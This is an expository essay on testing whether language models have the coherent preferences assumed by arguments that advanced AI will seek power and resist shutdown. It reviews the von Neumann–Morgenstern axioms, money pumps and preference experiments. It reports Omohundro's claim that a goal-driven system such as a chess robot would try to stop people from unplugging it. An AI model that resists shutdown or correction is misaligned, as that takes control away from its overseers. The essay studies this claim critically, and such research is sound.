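# Testing AI systems for the coherence that instrumental convergence and shutdown resistance presuppose

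## The coherence argument and the axioms it uses

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. An agent, such as a person, company or program, gives each possible outcome a number, its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the option with the highest total. Suppose a commuter gives arriving on time a utility of 10, arriving late 4 and missing the meeting 0. A fast but unreliable road, with a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of missing the meeting, has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. A slow road that always gets the commuter there late has an expected utility of 4, so the commuter takes the fast one.

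Economists use the theory to describe people or to advise them. Some AI safety researchers use it to make a forecast. They argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will come to choose as if they maximised expected utility, however their designers built them, and that such systems will be hard to control. "As if" matters here, because nobody in this debate needs the system to compute any sums internally. An agent is coherent, in this sense, if it satisfies the conditions under which some utility function represents its choices. The argument runs:

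1. An agent that does not choose as if maximising expected utility will, in some situations, pursue a dominated strategy: a course of choice worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will choose as if maximising expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility have reason, under almost any utility function, to gather resources and to keep themselves running and unmodified.
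5. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to seek power and to resist correction, which means acting to avoid shutdown or modification.

The fourth step is a form of instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means.

### Omohundro's original claim

The argument appears to begin with Steve Omohundro, whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was developing software that improves itself. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) conceded that it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms. It is easier to argue that violating them puts the system at a disadvantage. He therefore recast the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", which are anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from its own point of view. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco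 to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving from one city to the next and paying for petrol.

Evolution removes only the irrationalities that were harmful in past environments, so animals can keep others. Omohundro's example was a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had not encountered bumpers. An AI system that can inspect and rewrite itself, however, has an incentive to look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro concluded that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, and that such an agent will have drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) is slightly more cautious. It says that self-improving systems will strive to *approximate* rational economic behaviour, and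 that the drives are tendencies that will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them. The usual example is a chess robot, which Omohundro (2009) described in *AGI-08 Talk*. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone who tries to unplug it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is the best-known later statement of the argument. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should care about expected utility, and answers that if no utility function fits an agent's behaviour, the agent must somewhere give up things it wants and get nothing in return.

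### The four axioms

The mathematics behind all this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

The coherence argument is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Lotteries can be mixed to make new ones. For example, Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, mixes two lotteries over the same three outcomes, playing (0.7, 0.3, 0) with probability 0.6 and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with probability 0.4, which gives the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In general, pX + (1−p)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.

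*Completeness.* For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. A diner choosing between soup and salad either prefers one or is indifferent, and an indifferent diner will prefer the soup if it comes with a free bread roll. The axiom rules out preferential gaps, where a lack of preference survives a small improvement to one of the options. For example, a student torn between law and music may still be torn after the law firm adds £100 to the salary.

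*Transitivity.* For all X, Y and Z, if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, likes coffee at least as much as water.

*Independence.* For all X, Y and Z and every probability p strictly between 0 and 1, if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z. Suppose a family prefers a week in the mountains to a week at the beach, but there is a 50% chance that work will keep them at home whichever they book. They should still book the mountains, since the week at home is the same in both plans. People most famously violate this axiom in the choices known as the Allais paradox.

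*Continuity.* For all X, Y and Z, if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z. Let X be a good sandwich from across the road, Y a dull one from the fridge and Z a car accident. Continuity requires that some risk of the accident above zero is small enough to accept for the better sandwich, and that some risk short of certainty is too large.

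The strict preferences in that last statement are easy to weaken by mistake. Li encoded the axioms in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and wrote continuity with the condition X ≽ Y ≽ Z and X ≻ Z. When Y is X itself, the axiom requires some mixture of X and the worse Z to be preferred to X, which independence rules out. As written, Li's axioms are therefore consistent only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. The textbook theorem is unaffected, but a test that used Li's wording would find a violation in every agent that strictly preferred one lottery to another.

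### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all X and Y,

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P(x in X) · u(x) ≥ Σ P(x in Y) · u(x),

where each sum runs over the possible outcomes x. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures.

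The proof builds the utility function from the agent's preferences. In the commuter's case, the best outcome, arriving on time, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, missing the meeting, gets 0. The commuter finds some gamble between those two exactly as good as arriving late for certain. If that gamble has a 40% chance of arriving on time, arriving late has a utility of 0.4, which is the earlier 4 out of 10 on a new scale. Completeness ensures that the commuter can compare every such gamble with arriving late, and continuity ensures that one of them is exactly as good. Independence lets that gamble replace "late" in any larger lottery, and transitivity keeps the resulting rankings consistent.

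The "only if" half of the theorem matters just as much for AI. The student with the preferential gap prefers law with the extra £100 to law without it, so law with the £100 needs a higher utility. But the student has no preference between music and either version of law, so music would need the same utility as both, which is impossible. A single preferential gap therefore rules out a utility function of this kind.

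The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent, one in terms of axioms and one in terms of a utility function. It does not cover trades, losses or dominated strategies, and it leaves open whether agents that fit neither description are harmed.

### Money pumps

Money-pump arguments are a different kind of argument, one that appeals to harm. A money pump is a series of trades that leads an agent to a dominated result. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a professor who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. The professor prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it offers more prestige for slightly less money, and prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each switch, so after three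 switches the professor has the original contract and $60 less.

The professor's cyclic preferences lead to ruin only if the professor is also willing to pay for each improvement and doesn't look ahead. Suppose the professor knows that the dean will offer exactly three trades and will charge only for the last. The professor can foresee accepting that last trade, which would mean paying for the original contract. So the professor refuses the trade before it, keeps the assistant professorship and pays nothing. Gustafsson replies with a sequence in which foresight no longer helps, because the offer to pay comes first and refusing it leads, by the professor's own foreseeable choices, to something the professor likes less. But this money pump still works only if agents disregard options they can no longer reach, and if "the contract, minus a fee" is the same outcome whether or not the agent could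 have kept the contract for free.

Gustafsson's book presents its money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence as compelling, but for continuity it has only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove any risk of disaster, however tiny, which looks odd but is not a guaranteed loss. The pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness, and an agent with preferential gaps can avoid the pump for completeness by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

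### Whether any theorem supports the first step

The first step of the coherence argument is that agents who are not expected-utility maximisers pursue dominated strategies. The theorems that writers usually cite do not establish this, although writers often say that "coherence theorems" have. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey contain nothing about dominance. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links avoiding dominated policies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

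Omohundro's derivation has the same gap. In his example, an agent with a loop of strict preferences drives in circles around the San Francisco Bay. This supports acyclicity, the absence of such loops. Transitivity is a stronger condition and completeness is a separate one, so an agent can have no loops and still have no utility function, as with the student torn between law and music.

A defender of the argument can fairly reply that any plain-English summary of a theorem will leave out some of its conditions. With the conditions restored, the cited results still apply to competent action, and show that an agent that already has complete and transitive preferences, and that avoids dominated policies, will look like an expected-utility maximiser. One can even prove small theorems from the absence of money pumps. For example, if an agent puts a price on every move from one state of the world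 to another, and no circuit of moves loses it money, then its willingness to pay contains no loops. But an agent with a price for every move has already compared every pair of states, so the set-up assumes completeness. The reply therefore supports only a conditional version of the first step, and gives no reason to think that an AI system will meet the condition.

### A requirement and a prediction

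Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent *ought* to satisfy the axioms. No experiment can refute this claim, because on that view an agent that breaks an axiom is irrational. The coherence argument depends instead on the prediction that advanced AI systems *will* satisfy the axioms, and a single well-designed test can count against that prediction.

Predicting that a system will become coherent also requires a way for the threat of loss to change it. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021, written mainly by Katja Grace) lists roughly what this would take. The system has to notice the inconsistency, which may be a logical relation among preferences it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to be worth acting on. The system has to respond by becoming more consistent, instead of deciding that losing the money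 was fine, and it has to be able to alter its own preferences. Developers could also make the system more consistent themselves, under similar conditions. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, perhaps so weak that it often makes no difference.

Human institutions give some support to that doubt. Suppose one director of a company ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the third ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Company boards have long used majority voting in competitive markets, and competition has not ended the practice. Either the losses from such cycles are rare or the benefits of majority voting outweigh them.

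So finding out whether AI systems are coherent requires testing them. Researchers have begun to do this. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, evaluates language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But AI Impacts points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that history above all others. A test therefore has to specify what the options are, and what counts as preferring one, before a choice can violate an axiom.

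The other question is how much coherence the predictions require, and over which options. In 2007, Omohundro derived self-preservation from the full expected utility framework. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) uses only the goal of playing good chess and the fact that a machine can't play when it is switched off. If this shorter argument is sufficient, a system could fail every test of the independence axiom and still resist shutdown. If the argument implicitly relies on some of the axioms, a system that violates those axioms might let people switch it off.

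## What counts as a preference and an outcome in a test

The axioms constrain preferences over outcomes, but an experimenter sees only choices between descriptions. For example, the experimenter sees that a language model answered "A" when option A was $3,000 and option B was a car. The experimenter needs one rule for inferring preferences from choices and another for deciding when two descriptions refer to the same outcome. The same answers may look coherent under one pair of rules but not under another.

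Much depends on these rules, as in the case of a simple agent that always picks the option labelled A, whatever that option is. Real language models sometimes choose this way.

### Three readings of a choice

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants to train AI systems that have no preference about when people shut them down, which requires a definition of preference that a trainer can apply. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. Thornley does not claim that preference in the everyday sense is only behaviour.

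This definition requires no theory of what goes on inside the system, but "deterministically" is hard to establish from a few trials. An agent that picks X 74% of the time will still pick it in all ten trials of about one ten-trial test in twenty. With language models, whether the system has a preference can also depend on a software setting called temperature. A model gives each possible answer a probability. At temperature 1 the software samples from those probabilities, and at temperature 0 it takes the most likely answer every time. A model that puts 51% on X and 49% on Y therefore has a preference at temperature 0 but not at temperature 1.

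Published tests use different temperatures. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, and mostly asked each question ten times at temperature 1. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reused some of those outcomes at temperature 0. Anyone who applies Thornley's definition has to state the temperature, and what matters for safety is presumably the temperature at which people will run the system.

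Some economists hold that an agent without a preference sticks with the status quo. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) develops a theory of choice that allows for this and includes the standard theory as a special case. Suppose a tenant in one flat turns down a move to another, and would also have turned down the reverse move. On this view, the tenant has no preference between the flats, though each choice is quite predictable. To find this out, an experimenter has to offer the swap in both directions. Thornley notes that some sets of options have no obvious status quo, as when a model is asked which of two states of the world it would prefer. The experimenter can invent a status quo ("you already own the car"), but doing so may change the answer.

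The third reading is a random utility model, in which choices follow a utility scale plus random error. An agent can then prefer coffee to tea and still take tea now and again. Mazeika and colleagues use a version named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. The utility of each option x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

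where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The other common version, the logit model, gives each option a single number u and sets

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

If coffee has a mean utility of 1.2 and tea 0.4, each with variance 0.32, the difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is also 0.8. The Thurstone model therefore predicts coffee with probability Φ(1), or 84%. The logit model with the same mean utilities predicts only 69%, because it assumes more error on that scale. It would need a utility difference of 1.67 to predict 84%.

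Testing either the Thurstone or the logit model takes at least three options, because with only two, some difference in utility will fit any choice rate. If an agent takes coffee over tea 84% of the time and tea over water 84% of the time, and all three options have the same variance in utility, the Thurstone model predicts that it will take coffee over water about 98% of the time, and the logit model predicts about 97%. An observed rate of 60% would be strong evidence against both models.

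If an agent takes coffee 84 times out of 100, it has no preference on Thornley's definition, but on the random utility reading it prefers coffee and made 16 errors. The first reading suits Thornley, who needs to know what a system will do reliably, and the second suits someone forecasting average behaviour, who can tolerate errors. But the same choices can pass or fail a test of completeness or transitivity depending on which reading the tester adopts.

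The Thurstone model also handles small improvements badly. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the errors on the two options are independent, so the model predicts that an agent choosing between coffee and the same coffee with a free biscuit will take the biscuit only a little more than half the time. Most people who like biscuits would take it every time. This matters for the sweetening test, which relies on such improvements.

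### The agent that always picks A

The behavioural definition doesn't specify whether an option's label is part of the option. For example, an agent might always take coffee when coffee is option A and tea is option B, but always take tea when the labels are swapped. An experimenter who applies the definition to each labelling separately will conclude that the agent strictly prefers coffee to tea and tea to coffee. One who shuffles the labels and looks only at the drinks will find that the agent takes each half the time and conclude that it has no preference.

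The status quo reading does worse. The agent swaps when it is told that it already has tea and is offered coffee as A, and it also swaps when it is told that it has coffee and is offered tea as A. On this reading, it seems to strongly prefer whichever drink it doesn't have.

Suppose an AI asked to choose between coffee and tea answers "A" whichever drink is listed first. A random utility model can represent this if the experimenter averages over both orders, which gives each drink 50% and therefore equal utility. Mazeika and colleagues average in this way and have some evidence that it is justified. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model uses "always pick A" to express indifference when forced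 to choose. Averaging also improved their predictions of held-out choices across a wide range of models.

That is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't generally prefer the letter A, since it stops choosing by the label once the sums differ by enough. It is weaker evidence of strict indifference, because the sums tested were $2,000 below and $7,000 above the point where GPT-4o chose by the label, and steps that large can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

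Averaging over the two orders, though, lets an agent that always picks A pass as coherent. It scores 50% on every pair, which perfectly fits a model in which all outcomes have the same utility. The main measure that Ajayi and colleagues use has the same flaw. For each outcome, they wrote three weaker and three stronger versions and compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives, asking ten times in each order. A model passes the comparison with an alternative if it never chooses a stronger version less often than a weaker one. The agent that always picks A chooses every version exactly half the time, so it would pass all 3,000 comparisons. It would do badly on another of their measures, which compares the seven versions with each other, because it would choose the better version only half the time. A test needs some questions like these, where indifference counts as a wrong answer.

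### Whether any behaviour can break an axiom

Any history of behaviour fits some utility function, so the agent that always picks A can be excused, and so can every other agent. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs an objection to the coherence argument that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based on this point. A creature that just twitches on the ground maximises expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever it in fact does in each situation, where a situation includes the entire past, and 0 to anything else. Since the same can be done for every behaviour, knowing that a system maximises expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do.

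The agent that always picks A maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to any history in which every choice was A, and 0 to any other. If A is "shut down" and B is "keep running", the agent shuts down, and this maximises its utility because every choice in the resulting history was A. So an agent can satisfy every axiom over whole histories and show no tendency to preserve itself. The coherence argument needs the agent's preferences to be about something narrower than whole histories.

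In reinforcement learning, a system learns from numerical rewards, and its policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* points out that every policy is optimal under some way of assigning rewards to combinations of states and actions. A useful measure of coherence therefore has to limit which rewards it considers.

One limit is to count only states of the world at a single moment as outcomes. Richard Ngo examined this limit in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). His traveller circles the San Francisco Bay, as Omohundro's did, and pays $50 for each of the three legs. If whole courses of events can be outcomes, the traveller may simply like round trips. Under the limit, though, the traveller has paid $150 to return to the start, and could have stayed there for nothing.

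Ngo finds two problems with snapshots. First, they exclude some sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read a certain book in each of the next thousand years, and no single snapshot shows whether that happened. Second, snapshots are too detailed, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller is older and remembers the trip. An observer has to ignore such differences to find a violation, but no theorem requires the agent to ignore them. Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but kept the broad conclusion.

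For an experiment, that conclusion seems too strong. A tester can stipulate that only money and location count, and ask whether the agent is coherent over those. If it pays $150 to go round in a circle, it is either wasting money or interested in something that isn't on the list, and more trials can help tell which. An agent that likes round trips should readily buy a $10 tour of all three cities. Resources are a natural choice for the list, since the coherence argument ends in a prediction about them. If an agent wants things that money buys and doesn't care how it spends the money, paying for nothing leaves it worse off by its own standards.

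If the outcomes are sums of money, an agent that always picks option A takes $1,000 over $10,000 whenever the smaller sum is listed first. The agent could still be coherent if it is indifferent between the two sums. To call it incoherent, the tester must also assume that more money is better.

Grace replies to Shah that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could still make some behaviour more likely. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $7 to a version with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to things. But if the mechanisms that drive it actually favour having a membership, having a better one and having money, they are working against each other, and the program or its makers have a reason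 to fix that. Grace expects the repaired system to resemble the old one, because she thinks pressure towards coherence favours ordinary goals, pursued with less waste. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a strong preference for one particular sequence of trades.

This reply works only if preferences exist apart from behaviour. Commenting on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody knows how to identify such preferences, and that Grace's own suggestion, a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, is itself behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to the health points of a video-game character, which are useful for proving neat theorems about games but not much help in designing an artificial liver. In the same discussion, Shah and Grace disagreed less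 than the titles of their pieces suggest. Shah accepted that the argument makes sense for systems that already have goals in some weak sense, but doubted the earlier step from being intelligent to having any goals.

Grace's reply leads to different predictions for different agents that pick A. A system that doesn't respond to what the options contain has no conflict to resolve, so it will keep picking A. GPT-4o does respond to the contents, and in the example above it chose by label only when the options were close in value. Choosing that way lost little value, so the pressure to change should be weak.

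### Axioms for a finite number of questions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover every possible lottery, while a test asks a limited number of questions. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore recommends theorems that economists designed for finite data. Some axioms, including continuity, have no testable content for a finite collection of options. For example, a model that refuses a one-in-a-million risk of a car accident to get a sandwich from across the road might accept a one-in-a-billion risk, and no finite list of refusals rules out that it would accept some smaller risk. A study that reports violations of continuity has added an assumption, such as a smallest risk worth considering.

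Andrews's main example of a finite test is a theorem by Sydney Afriat about purchases. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears, when four apples and two pears would have cost £8. The next week apples cost £2 and pears £1, and the shopper spends £10 on four apples and two pears, when the first week's basket would have cost £8. Each purchase implies that the shopper prefers the basket they bought to the cheaper one, but both preferences can't hold for someone with fixed tastes who would rather have more fruit. Afriat proved that if a set of purchases contains no such contradiction, directly or through a chain of baskets, then some utility function fits all of them.

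The theorem also guarantees that this function can be continuous and can increase with the amount of each good. Assuming continuity therefore doesn't further restrict which purchases fit, much as with lotteries. The test does depend on the requirement that more is better, because without it total indifference would explain any purchases.

If a model passes such a test, no other test of that kind of rationality could fail it on the same answers. But the questions may have been easy, since almost any shopper will pass if the budgets rarely overlap in a way that allows contradictory choices. Andrews suggests using more goods and more budgets than is practical in experiments on people, and perhaps a second AI model to search for questions likely to expose a contradiction.

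### Rules for questioning a language model

The tester should fix the outcomes before seeing any answers, because a tester who has seen them can explain away any violation by describing the outcomes more finely. In the test by Ajayi and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote weaker and stronger versions of each outcome, people reviewed them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had to rank the versions in the intended order. 100 of the 146 sets passed. The ranking check removes badly written questions, but it also defines "better" by GPT-5.5's judgement, so a model with unusual but consistent values could look incoherent.

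Testers should vary the wording and order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with labels such as Red and Blue, and in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. The utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and its smaller version correlated strongly across these variations. But even when the correlation over a long list is high, options that are close together can switch order. Andrews would count an inconsistency between two wordings of the same problem as a violation, whereas averaging turns it into a tie, so the agent that always picks A would be inconsistent under Andrews's rule but look indifferent after averaging. Testers should therefore report the answers for each order and wording as well as the average.

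The model should play one role throughout a test. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, the fitted utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Pooling answers from different roles would produce many contradictions that belong to no single agent. Andrews recommends assigning a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within it. The results then describe the model in that role, which may differ from its role in deployment.

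Finally, the tester should say whether the prompt gave the model a goal. If it told the model to maximise a user's bank balance, and the choices are transitive, the experiment has shown that the model can follow that instruction consistently, not that it has coherent goals of its own. Consistent pursuit of an assigned goal is also relevant to safety, since Omohundro's chess robot got its goal from its designers. Mazeika and colleagues gave the model no such goal and asked which state of the world it would prefer, but its choices didn't lead to anyone receiving a car or $3,000. Their data are stated preferences, and a model could be consistent in those and still waste money when it has a real budget.

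## Completeness and the difference between a gap and indifference

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but not to have a preferential gap. An indifferent agent likes each option at least as much as the other, while an agent with a gap likes neither at least as much as the other. An agent with a gap can therefore still lack a preference after one of the options is slightly improved.

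One way to picture a gap is as a disagreement between several utility functions. In a model that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1962, an agent has a set U of utility functions, and

X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U,

where E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X. Take the student torn between law and music. Suppose that on one utility function law is £10,000 a year better than music, and that on another, which gives more weight to creative work, music is £10,000 a year better than law. The functions disagree, so the student has no preference. Adding £100 to the law salary doesn't change that, although both functions rank law with the £100 above law without it. If the set contains only one function, the student's preferences are complete.

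Beliefs can produce gaps too. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, the agent has one utility function but several probability estimates, and can rank two options only when all the estimates give the same ranking. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies. This person may be unsure how much risk they are willing to bear (imprecise tastes) or how likely they are to fall ill (imprecise beliefs).

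### What a forced choice hides

A student who is undecided between law and music will name one if a careers adviser insists on an answer, and so would an indifferent student. Danan (2005) points out in *Dissertation Abstract* that a person with complete preferences could have made any choice an undecided person makes from a pair. Asking again doesn't help much, because either student may give different answers on different days.

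Asking about more options doesn't help either if the experimenter reads every choice as a preference. *An algebraic approach to revealed preferences* (2021) cites a result that completeness adds no empirical content to a theory that already requires transitivity. Any choices that fit a transitive preference with gaps also fit one without gaps, because a theorist can always fill in the missing rankings consistently.

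This changes if the experimenter assumes that an undecided agent may take either option. The student could then choose plain law over music on Monday, turn down law with the extra £100 for music on Tuesday, and choose law with the £100 over plain law on Wednesday. These choices form a loop even though there is none in the student's preferences. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that consumers with transitive but incomplete preferences can behave this way when they have to choose. The standard test for gaps looks for this pattern.

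### The sweetening test

Thornley illustrates gaps with ice cream. Let X be pistachio, Y mint, and Y+ mint with chocolate chips. The test has four steps:

1. Find two options that the agent chooses about equally often, counting both orders of presentation. Say it takes pistachio 50 times out of 100 and mint 50 times.
2. Check that the improvement is an improvement. Say the agent takes mint with chocolate chips over plain mint 98 times out of 100. If it didn't, a continued split in the next step might only mean that it doesn't care about chocolate.
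3. Offer pistachio against mint with chocolate chips.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with an improved pistachio and plain mint.

An indifferent agent should take the mint with chocolate chips almost every time in step 3. It likes mint at least as much as pistachio and prefers mint with chips to plain mint, so by transitivity it prefers mint with chips to pistachio. In the logit model, pistachio and mint have equal utility, so mint with chips should beat pistachio 98% of the time, just as it beats plain mint. If the agent has a gap, its choices can stay evenly split. Chance usually puts the count between 40 and 60 in 100 even choices, so a result of 53 would fit a gap and be far from the 98 expected under indifference.

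### Errors that look like a gap

An agent with complete preferences that fluctuate can produce the same result. Suppose the student has the two utility functions described above but uses only one at a time, depending on mood, and each mood is equally common. The student's preferences are then complete at every moment. Over 100 days, though, the student chooses law over music about half the time, chooses law with the extra £100 over music about half the time, and always chooses law with the £100 over plain law.

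Any random utility model in which Y and Y+ share most of their error will behave like this. Let pistachio and mint have the same average utility, and let chocolate chips add 0.1 to mint. A craving for mint raises the utility of both mint flavours equally, so it cancels out when the agent compares them. If the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.05, the agent chooses mint with chips over plain mint with probability Φ(0.1/0.05) = Φ(2), or 98%. The craving doesn't cancel out when the agent compares mint with pistachio. If the error in that comparison has a standard deviation of 2, the agent chooses mint with chips over pistachio with probability Φ(0.1/2) = Φ(0.05), or 52%. 100 trials would be too few to distinguish this from an even split.

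Step 4 rules out the simpler error models. If each option has an independent error, as in the Thurstone model, the split in step 3 could still arise because pistachio alone has a very large error. But then improved pistachio wouldn't reliably beat plain pistachio. If both improved flavours beat their plain versions 98% of the time, then under the independent-error model at least one of them should beat the other plain flavour about 93% of the time or more. Two even splits would refute that model, but not the model with shared errors.

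Philosophers also disagree about what such cases show. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, considers someone comparing a career in law with one as a clarinettist. This person's preferences can be interpreted as incomplete or as indeterminate, which can mean that the person has a complete ranking but nothing settles which one. Sweetening alone doesn't seem to be enough to tell which interpretation is right.

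Larger sweeteners help somewhat. If the shared errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, improvements worth 1, 2 and 4 should raise the share of choices for mint from 50% to 69%, 84% and 98%. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has a gap would stay at 50% until the gap closed, then jump to nearly 100%. But the student with two moods would also jump once the law salary had risen by more than £10,000. And instead of tossing a fair coin, an agent with a gap might choose mint more often as the mint improves, without ever forming a firm preference.

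Tests are more informative if they let the agent avoid choosing. A student whose preferences change with mood has a favourite at any given moment and no reason to let a coin decide, whereas a student with a gap may be glad to let it. Charging the agent to avoid the choice then separates gaps from indifference, because an indifferent agent has no reason to pay even a penny to put it off.

Each of these options has a weakness. A student who expects to feel differently next week might pay to wait. Some people with complete preferences prefer a mixture of two gambles to either one, as a hedge, so they would pay for the coin toss. Experiments on people have dealt with these possibilities one at a time.

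### Experiments on people

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested whether people would give up money to postpone a choice. Participants came to the laboratory twice and chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely gains. They could commit in the first session and get a small bonus, or leave the choice until the second. Someone who is indifferent between the two options should take the bonus. Participants gave it up often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete. The amount of indecision was about the same for safer and riskier lotteries.

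This rules out indifference, but people may also wait because they expect to learn something or like to keep their options open. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) makes this objection to all experiments that let participants defer. It therefore applies to Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, who found that people chose more consistently when they could defer at a small cost than when they had to choose.

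In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn B held 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn A had a known ratio, which changed by five balls with each question, so that its chance of winning ran from 0% to 100% over 21 questions. In each question, participants could pick an urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device picked one.

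In effect this is a series of sweetening tests, with five percentage points as the sweetener. Someone who is indifferent when urn A offers 40% should prefer urn A at 45%, so people with complete preferences of the usual kinds should tick the middle box at most once. Of the 35 participants whose answers Cettolin and Riedl analysed, 48% ticked it at least twice.

Those people may have been careless, or may not have cared about differences of five points. To test this, Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a guaranteed €7.50 for a new group. In that group, 90% ticked the middle box at most once, which makes general carelessness an unlikely explanation. In a third experiment, they raised the prize on urn B to €20. If people were undecided because they had a range of estimates for urn B, they should now be undecided at higher chances of winning from urn A, since it takes better odds to match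 the larger prize. Participants did tick the middle box significantly more often when urn A offered a 55% or 60% chance.

Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured how wide such ranges are. In one question, participants compared a series of sure amounts with a lottery that had equal chances of paying $20 or nothing. For each amount, they chose a number from 0 to 10 that set the probability of getting one option instead of the other. Expected utility theory predicts an answer of 0 or 10 except at the single amount where a person is indifferent. Yet 72% of the 148 participants in the analysis gave answers between 0 and 10 for more than one amount. On average, their ranges ran from $5.30 to $11.90. Only 21% of participants had no range in any of the three questions of this type.

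Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that noise explains this. Noise should have less effect as the options differ more in value, but the ranges were wide, and participants' numbers changed in an orderly way down the list. But they accept that people who like to hedge would give similar answers even if their preferences were complete.

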